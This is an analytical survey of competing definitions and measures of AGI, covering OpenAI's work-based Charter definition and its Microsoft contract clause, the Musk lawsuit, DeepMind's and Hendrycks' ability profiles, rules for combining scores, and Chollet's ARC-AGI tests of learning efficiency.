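The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index the following month. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had done, including product videos, architectural designs and computer games. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

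Both scores are for systems from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two measures of "economic work" than for judging current AI. Both measures date from the same autumn, relied on human judges, and used professionals' work as the standard, but their scores differed by a factor of about 19.

The size of the tasks probably explains part of the gap. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects averaged nearly 29. Longer projects leave more room for errors. If a system gets each step right 70% of the time, and one bad step spoils the result, it completes a ten-step project only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}\approx 0.028$). Real projects can survive some bad steps, and their steps don't fail independently, but the calculation shows how a system that looks nearly competent on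 single tasks could still fail almost every whole project.

The kinds of work also differ. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models, whereas the freelance projects often require video, sound or three-dimensional models. Each is a fair sample of part of the economy, but both exclude physical work such as cleaning and roofing. Both also test finished pieces of work, so a high score on either would not show that a system could hold a job.

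### When money depended on the definition

OpenAI also put its definition of AGI in a contract, where vague wording matters more than in a mission statement. In 2019 Microsoft invested in the company and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page agreement later became public as a court exhibit. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

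The contract's definition is nearly the same as the Charter's, but it refers to a "system" rather than "systems". The contract therefore seems to require one system that can do most work by itself, whereas a thousand specialised programs could together satisfy the Charter.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later history of the clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that it had, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make.

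A later agreement, from 2023, apparently added a financial condition. The companies had not disclosed it, so the evidence is a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as adding to the work-based definition rather than replacing it.

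A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good advertising program, or build a machine that did every job and earn nothing because rivals had built one too. The profit condition is also open to dispute, because being able to generate profits is different from having generated them. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value, or whether ordinary income from a product would be enough. The condition is also somewhat at odds with OpenAI's own warning to investors, in a 2018 term sheet quoted in Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

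In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel's verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. OpenAI, an interested party, would no longer make the final decision, but the announcement did not define AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. The Decoder also complains that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or membership.

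OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again and replaced the conditions with dates.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
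| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Microsoft's cloud has exclusive rights until AGI, with some exceptions | Allowed for all products |

OpenAI (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and its announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. That is the natural reading, but it relies on a summary of the contract, not the text. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) confirms another part of the deal, that Microsoft will stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

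The changes to OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement are better evidence that the companies were uncomfortable depending on the Charter's definition of AGI than that the definition was impossible to apply. The companies first used the Charter's wording, then reportedly added a profit target, appointed a panel to decide, and finally settled on calendar dates. Both had expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so these changes fit the view that nobody could apply the definition reliably. But OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and both companies may have preferred predictable payments however precise the definition was.

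The day before the amendment, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

### The question a court never answered

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued the company in 2024. He asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Musk argued that such a ruling would put GPT-4 outside Microsoft's licence.

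The complaint made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know at first hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* reports that part of the case was that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. The article objects that other tests showed reasoning to be one of the model's weaknesses. Even if the complaint was right about reasoning, this would not show that GPT-4 met the Charter's definition, because a model could reason better than most people and still be unable to do most of their jobs. GPT-4 in 2023 could not run a reception desk or clean a room. Fletcher and Khan note that a later filing extended the claim to two successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

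By the time the case reached a California jury in spring 2026, the main issue was whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The Charter was one of the exhibits. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether his complaint had merit.

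The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims from the bench. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The trial therefore does not show how a court would interpret "most economically valuable work", or whether any model has met that standard.

### In defence of measuring work

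Supporters of the definition can admit that it reveals little about intelligence and reply that intelligence isn't what most people are worried about. A translator wants to know whether she will still have clients in five years, and a finance minister wants to know whether income tax will still pay for hospitals. They can argue that learning that machines outperform people at most paid work would answer both questions, however the machines reason, and even if they are a thousand narrow programs sold by the same company.

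This reply also answers the objection by Goldfeder and colleagues that a set of economically useful tasks is "clearly not general". A supporter of the definition can agree that the tasks are not general. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves hold that an AI can be extremely useful without being general, so it is hard to see why a definition meant to capture usefulness must also capture generality, and only the complaint about the name remains.

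The definition also suits OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI's Charter is largely about who benefits from AI, and it commits the company to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". Most adults get their income and much of their bargaining power from work, so a threshold based on work is a sensible warning sign that power could become concentrated.

A definition based on paid work is a poor warning sign for some dangers, because some of the most dangerous abilities account for a tiny share of wages. A system that could help someone design a pathogen, but couldn't cook, drive or look after a patient, might be a long way from doing most economically valuable work. OpenAI's Charter nevertheless attaches a safety promise to this concept of AGI. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would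 be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that promise would require agreeing on what counts as success, and then forecasting it.

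## Definitions based on the range of human mental abilities

The human mind has hardly changed since 1900, although the jobs people do for pay have changed a great deal. A definition based on mental abilities therefore avoids the problem that a growing list of tasks creates for OpenAI's Charter. Demis Hassabis has long favoured such a definition. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he told a summit in February 2026 that an AGI is a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can".

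Hassabis also suggested an "Einstein test", in which developers train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is very strict, because almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it. Exhibiting "all the cognitive abilities humans can" might mean matching a typical person or matching everything that any person has ever managed, and the Einstein test assumes the second.

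Three proposals since 2023 go into more detail. Two come from Google DeepMind and one from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues (2023) sort AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill. The lowest level they apply to AI is "Emerging", just below "Competent". A Competent system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general.

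The grid rates how well a system performs separately from how general it is, whereas a single score would combine the two. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of it, with Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and voice assistants such as Siri as "Competent Narrow AI". The grid lists Competent AGI and Virtuoso AGI as "not yet achieved".

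Readers disagree about where the grid puts language models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) says that systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. Both accounts have some basis, because the grid lists the best language models of the time as Competent Narrow AI for certain tasks, such as short essays and simple code. But the second account's claim that these systems are not at any level of genuine AGI is hard to reconcile with a level named "Emerging AGI".

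A system reaches a general level when it meets that level's percentile on "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as most. Suppose a system attempts ten equally weighted tasks and scores at the 95th percentile on six, the 60th on two, the 40th on one and the 10th on the last.

| Share of tasks that counts as "most" | Tasks at or above the 90th percentile | Tasks at or above the 50th percentile | Level |
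|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 of 10, enough | 8 of 10, enough | Expert |
| At least 80% | 6 of 10, too few | 8 of 10, enough | Competent |
| At least 90% | 6 of 10, too few | 8 of 10, too few | Below Competent |

The same results put the system at three different levels. Another criticism, which *Defining AI Agents* attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system competent at 45% of tasks and one competent at a single task would both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale grades generality by the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

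Morris and colleagues did not provide a test, so their placements are informed judgments rather than measured percentiles. Nobody appears to have published a full set of percentiles for any newer model either.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fill this gap in October 2025. Their standard was a well-educated adult, and they made it measurable by using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between people's scores on many tests. General intelligence is at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning below it and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests for individuals have followed the theory since about 2000. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's authors.

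The AGI score gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
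| Working memory | Put some nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

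The ten points for each broad ability are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for working out rules from examples (induction), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 earned all of these points except two of the four for induction and the one for adapting.

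Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind the score and give examples, but they don't fix a set of questions. Anyone can then test a system by hand with the best questions available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, because a tester can always write new questions. Two testers can also reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the missing memory to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every conversation. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to read each time, or by connecting it to a search tool. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns against mistaking them for real breadth of ability.

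In DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues treat tools differently. They would test the whole system, including any tools its maker has built in, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. An assistant that saved notes about its user could then get credit for remembering a name from yesterday. Each approach suits a different purpose. If someone with amnesia uses a diary to keep every appointment, a colleague may not need to know more than that, but a doctor would not conclude that the person's memory had recovered.

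In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* project's page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers have released many stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to the best systems now.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They argue that earlier efforts, including the CHC-based score, do not cover the full range of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people.

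Their list also has ten entries, but it divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Speed makes up a tenth of the CHC-based score, so running the same model on faster chips could bring it closer to AGI by that measure.

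Burnell and colleagues are also stricter about the tasks. They want testers to keep the tasks private, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and an independent organisation to check both the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Some of them should be easy for people but hard for AI.

Much of this did not exist when the framework came out. The paper showed profiles only for hypothetical systems, and it described large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition to fill those gaps and improve tests of executive functions. The competition ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June.

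People have built tasks for DeepMind's framework, including a benchmark for executive functions that one entrant submitted and described in a post, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). A competition entry still needs independent checking and results from a representative group of people before it can be used in the framework. DeepMind does not appear to have published a complete set of tasks, a human baseline or a profile of any real system.

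In November 2026, DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time and not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Its 544 prompts form 136 groups of four, each with one question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). They cover 20 elementary skills, such as counting and following directions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

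That result suggests that profiles are still jagged, since models that can do graduate-level mathematics sometimes miscount blocks on a table. But it doesn't provide the profile that the framework requires, because the exam tests 20 elementary skills rather than the ten faculties and leaves out harder tasks.

### One profile, several totals

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for the ten abilities, which gives the same result as averaging them. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean even more.

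GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The table shows what would happen if it scored one point out of ten instead and nothing else changed.

| Combining rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |

The average barely changes, while the geometric mean rises from zero to nearly half. Neither result seems right. Being unable to remember anything new is a more serious problem than the average reflects, but a system that remembers almost nothing isn't vastly better than one that remembers nothing.

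Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but have no long-term memory. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but that comparison fits a minimum score much better than the average they chose.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the average. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, so strength in one can't make up for the complete absence of another. His measure uses a family of means:

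$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ nears 0 and gives the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati averages the results over the range of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this averaged measure, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

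Using this measure means choosing a range for $p$ rather than a single rule. If $p$ ran from 0 to 1 instead, GPT-5 would score about 45%. The measure also has the same problem with zeros, since raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1 would raise its total from 24% to about 48%.

Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. The geometric mean of the profile above then becomes about 15% instead of 0. (He reports 16% because he uses a version of GPT-5's scores that averages 58%.) Using a thousandth of full marks would give 31%, and using a billionth would give 8%. The choice among these three amounts changes the total by a factor of about four, even though no memory test could distinguish them from zero or from one another.

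Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because easier puzzles would raise those results and end the match without any change in GPT-5.

The result also depends on how finely a theory divides the mind. Older versions of CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 10 on the combined ability. Its profile would then contain no zeros, and its geometric mean would be 54%. Dividing the abilities further lowers the mean. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing but 0 on three of the five skills within it, so Fourati's geometric mean for that ability is close to 0.

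The strict rules also give strange results for some people. A blind professor would score at or near zero for visual processing, so taking the minimum would put her general intelligence at about zero, while the average could still be around 80%. A blind person is plainly a general intelligence, which counts against Fourati's claim that an AI that fails completely at memory or perception can't be general. His argument is stronger for memory than for sight. This suggests that a good rule would treat some abilities as essential and others as replaceable, which none of these formulas does.

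A tester could instead require a minimum score for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* does this by requiring a system to pass a threshold in every area to reach a level. With a threshold of 3 out of 10, GPT-5 would fail only on memory storage, and with a threshold of 4 it would also fail on speed. Separate minimums make the reason for a failure easy to see, and the tester can set a higher minimum for memory than for musical judgment.

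The choice of averaging rule affects how close a system scores to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but not whether it has reached AGI, because every rule gives 100% to a system with full marks. The difference in scores matters for headlines about progress and for anyone who sets a pass mark below 100%. A lower pass mark would be reasonable, because few educated adults would get full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every part of the test. One part requires keeping a beat, which many graduates can't do.

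### Whether machine abilities group like human ones

CHC theory describes how people differ in their mental abilities. To develop it, psychologists gave many tests to many people and looked at which scores rose and fell together. For instance, people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, which suggests a shared underlying ability. Psychologists find such groups using factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests.

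The method can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Almost every adult can count five blocks on a table, so psychologists couldn't use a block-counting question to measure how adults differ, and a theory based on such differences doesn't need to include that ability. The same question can still be useful for testing an AI model.

The grouping of abilities also allows human tests to be short. A person who does well on a few hearing tests will usually do reasonably well on others, so a small sample of tests is enough to estimate the whole ability. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, judging musical notes or telling speech sounds apart. Its score of 6 out of 10 for auditory processing is therefore a much less reliable guide to how it would do on a new listening task than the same score would be for a person.

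Finding out how abilities group in machines generally requires scores from many systems. One system's uneven profile can't show this, just as one patient can't show how abilities group in people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier paper by Burnell and other colleagues, notes that until recently there were too few capable language models for such a study. Several groups have now done one.

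| Study | Models | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | Separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | A general factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a factor that mixes knowledge with reading and writing |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | A single factor with 75% of the variance |
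| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | A main component with 90% of the variance, but almost no correlation between tests of coding and of difficult knowledge |

The percentages measure how much of the difference among models a single number can account for. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests' average correlation with the general factor was 0.81, which squares to about 65.6%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), all ten tests correlated above 0.76 with the single factor.

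These results give some support to using a single AGI score. Psychologists find a general factor in people too. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, the exact weights on the tests matter less, because a model that leads under one set of weights will probably lead under another.

These results give less support to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use. CHC theory separates knowledge from reading and writing, and each of these two abilities counts for ten points in the AGI score. In Ilić and Gignac's data, they merged into one factor. If that holds for current models, a fifth of the AGI score may largely measure one ability twice. The 2023 study also found factors that don't match CHC abilities neatly. Its comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three were related but far from identical.

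The evidence for separate abilities comes from small samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes more than 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis, and by that standard samples of 29 and 19 are too small. The evidence for a general factor has a different weakness, because the models in these studies vary enormously in size and bigger models tend to do better at everything. Almost all abilities would correlate strongly in a sample of children aged 5 to 15 for a similar reason, since older children do better at everything. In the 2023 study, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. However, size explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so it can't fully account for that factor. Differences in training could also make abilities correlate.

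A strong general factor might also reflect the tests more than the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its result as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training. François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence raises a similar doubt.

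None of the four studies settles whether the ten CHC abilities exist in machines. They relied mainly on written tests, so they can't show whether hearing, vision or the storage of new memories form separate abilities in AI systems. To find out, researchers would have to test all ten abilities in many systems of similar size but different design. If CHC theory fits machines, scores on two memory tests should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a vision test.

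### Humans as the only example

Hendrycks and colleagues justify using a theory of human abilities by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues claim only that human capabilities are a key reference point. They admit that some aspects of human thought are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that such systems are likely to have mental processes that people lack.

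The defence does justify starting with people. Anyone designing a test of general intelligence needs some idea of what to include, and a century of research on human minds is a better guide than guesswork. The defence also supports treating human breadth as sufficient for general intelligence. If people count as generally intelligent, so would a system that could do everything they can.

The fact that humans are generally intelligent doesn't show that general intelligence requires the full range of human mental abilities. All known life is on Earth, so biologists sensibly look for water and carbon when they search other planets. But they would be wrong to define life by everything that living things on Earth have in common, because an organism elsewhere might lack one of those features and still be alive. Similarly, an AI system might have no sense of rhythm and a memory very unlike human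 memory, and still solve a wider range of problems than any person.

Goldfeder and colleagues would also object that the defence assumes humans have general intelligence, which they dispute. Even if human minds are the broadest known, that is no reason to treat 100% on a human scale as the point where generality begins.

The defence also doesn't favour any particular list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both started from research on humans, but the first group's list includes speed and mathematics, while the second's includes attention and metacognition. The defence doesn't justify equal weights either. GPT-5 averaged 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Raising the combined weight of the first three from 30% to 60% would increase its total from 57% to 74%, and Hendrycks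 and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable.

Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a hypothesis, which makes the choice easier to test. They predict that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If a system scored very badly on attention but could still do everything that most people can do, that would be a reason to take attention off the list for machines.

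## Definitions based on how fast a system learns

Hendrycks and colleagues base a fifth of their AGI score on general knowledge and on reading and writing, which people acquire mostly by study. François Chollet argued against counting such abilities six years earlier, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He says a test of generality should measure how efficiently a system gains new skills, because an efficient learner can learn to read and write by itself. A score for skills a system already has also doesn't show how it acquired them.

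### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can get a high score on any task they know in advance by giving the system built-in knowledge or training data, without making it any better at tasks they did not foresee.

An early example of built-in knowledge is ANALOGY, a program that a researcher named Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Evans worked out how to solve the puzzles and programmed in his method, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to Evans. Something similar happened with chess. The AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, several kinds of learning and study from books. Human players do use all of these, but Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, and nothing in it carried over to tasks unlike board games.

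A program can also become skilled through large amounts of training data. For example, a program could play a video game using a table of millions of situations, each stored with the best move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar one in the table and copy its move. With enough entries it could play superbly, although it would only be matching new cases to nearly identical old ones. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

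Chollet doesn't object to using large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge to produce skill when skill is the only goal, as with a program that only has to play chess, but he doesn't think this should count as progress towards general intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that a concept as broad as intelligence can be reduced to it. An elderly judge might be slow to learn a new card game and still weigh evidence better than anyone else in the courthouse. Chollet could answer that every case is new and that judging it well is a kind of adaptation, but "efficient learning" would then cover far more than tests of learning usually measure.

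### The formula and its uncomputable terms

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified notation, his formula is

$$I=\operatorname*{average}_{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right].$$

| Symbol | Meaning | How a tester could get it |
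|---|---|---|
| $T$ | A task within the agreed scope | By choice |
| $\omega_T$ | The value placed on the task | By choice |
| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill required | By choice |
| $C$, $p_C$ | A course of training that leads to that skill, and its probability | By choice or estimate |
| $G_{T,C}$ | Generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the simplest answer to the training examples does not contain | Not computable |
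| $P_T$ | Priors, the share of the solution that the system has at the start | Not computable |
| $E_{T,C}$ | Experience, the new information about the solution that training supplies, as a share of the solution | Not computable |

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and the simplest answer to the training examples lacks 400 of those bits, so $G$ is 0.4. Two systems each start with 100 of the bits and learn to solve the task, but one takes in 300 bits of relevant information during training and the other takes in 700. The first scores $0.4/(0.1+0.3)=1$ and the second $0.4/(0.1+0.7)=0.5$, although they are now equally skilled. If the test had matched the training examples exactly, $G$ would have been zero and both systems would have scored zero, which is why the table of memorised moves gets no credit.

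All three terms in the fraction depend on the length of a shortest program, or Kolmogorov complexity, so no one can calculate them in general. Legg and Veness worked around the same problem in universal intelligence by sampling random programs. Sampling doesn't help with priors, because a tester would have to know how much of a task's solution a trained neural network already contains, and no one can determine that by examining the network.

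*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes this idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required, and notes that researchers can quantify these terms in different ways. Chollet's version has no term for computing time or energy, so a system that learns from three examples after a month of calculation scores the same as one that learns from them in a second.

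### Why Chollet wants a human yardstick

The definition in the formula does not mention people. They enter through the scope and the priors, and Chollet puts them there deliberately.

Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. They pack flat shapes together easily, struggle with solid ones, and are effectively helpless in four dimensions. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would not survive on most planets in the universe.

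He draws the opposite conclusion from this shared premise. If every intelligence is relative to a range of tasks, a tester has to pick a range, and he thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only range anyone can meaningfully assess. He therefore argues that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one.

The argument shows that a test needs some range of tasks, but not that the range must be limited to tasks people can do. People can judge performance on some tasks they can't do themselves. For example, biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against structures measured in a laboratory, even though no biologist could have made those predictions unaided.

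Chollet argues for human priors on grounds of fairness. If a test comparing people and machines requires knowledge that only one of them has, it measures that knowledge. He therefore wants tasks that need only "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think all people are born with. These assumptions cover objects (things hold together and don't vanish), agents (some things pursue goals), small numbers, and basic geometry. He rules out tasks that use words, arrows or anything else that people learn.

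He adds that a system with more extensive priors than these should not take such a test. Testing any large language model seems to break that rule, since developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and images beforehand. That training belongs in the denominator, whether one calls it "priors" or "experience".

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet turned the idea into a series of tests. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

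The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, believes that developers have since used extensive training to gain skill on both. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method. A model generates new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked, and it can repeat this millions of times. The private test puzzles are new, but the model has trained on so many similar ones that it hardly needs to adapt. As evidence, the paper cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 used the ARC puzzles' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although its instructions didn't mention that code.

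ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are meant to sample that ability.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a player has to discover that by pressing keys and watching what changes. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine rules that the player has met separately.

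To keep players from relying on what they already know, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They had software play each game at random for up to a million moves, to check that luck could not complete any level after the first. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too alike. This check is a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity because it compares programs that someone has written rather than the shortest possible programs.

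People without training can solve all the games. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private ones for a competition.

### Scoring by actions

*ARC-AGI-3* treats intelligence as efficiency and recognises that a system can spend data, time, computing power or risk. It counts only actions, meaning moves that affect the game. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

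$$s=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

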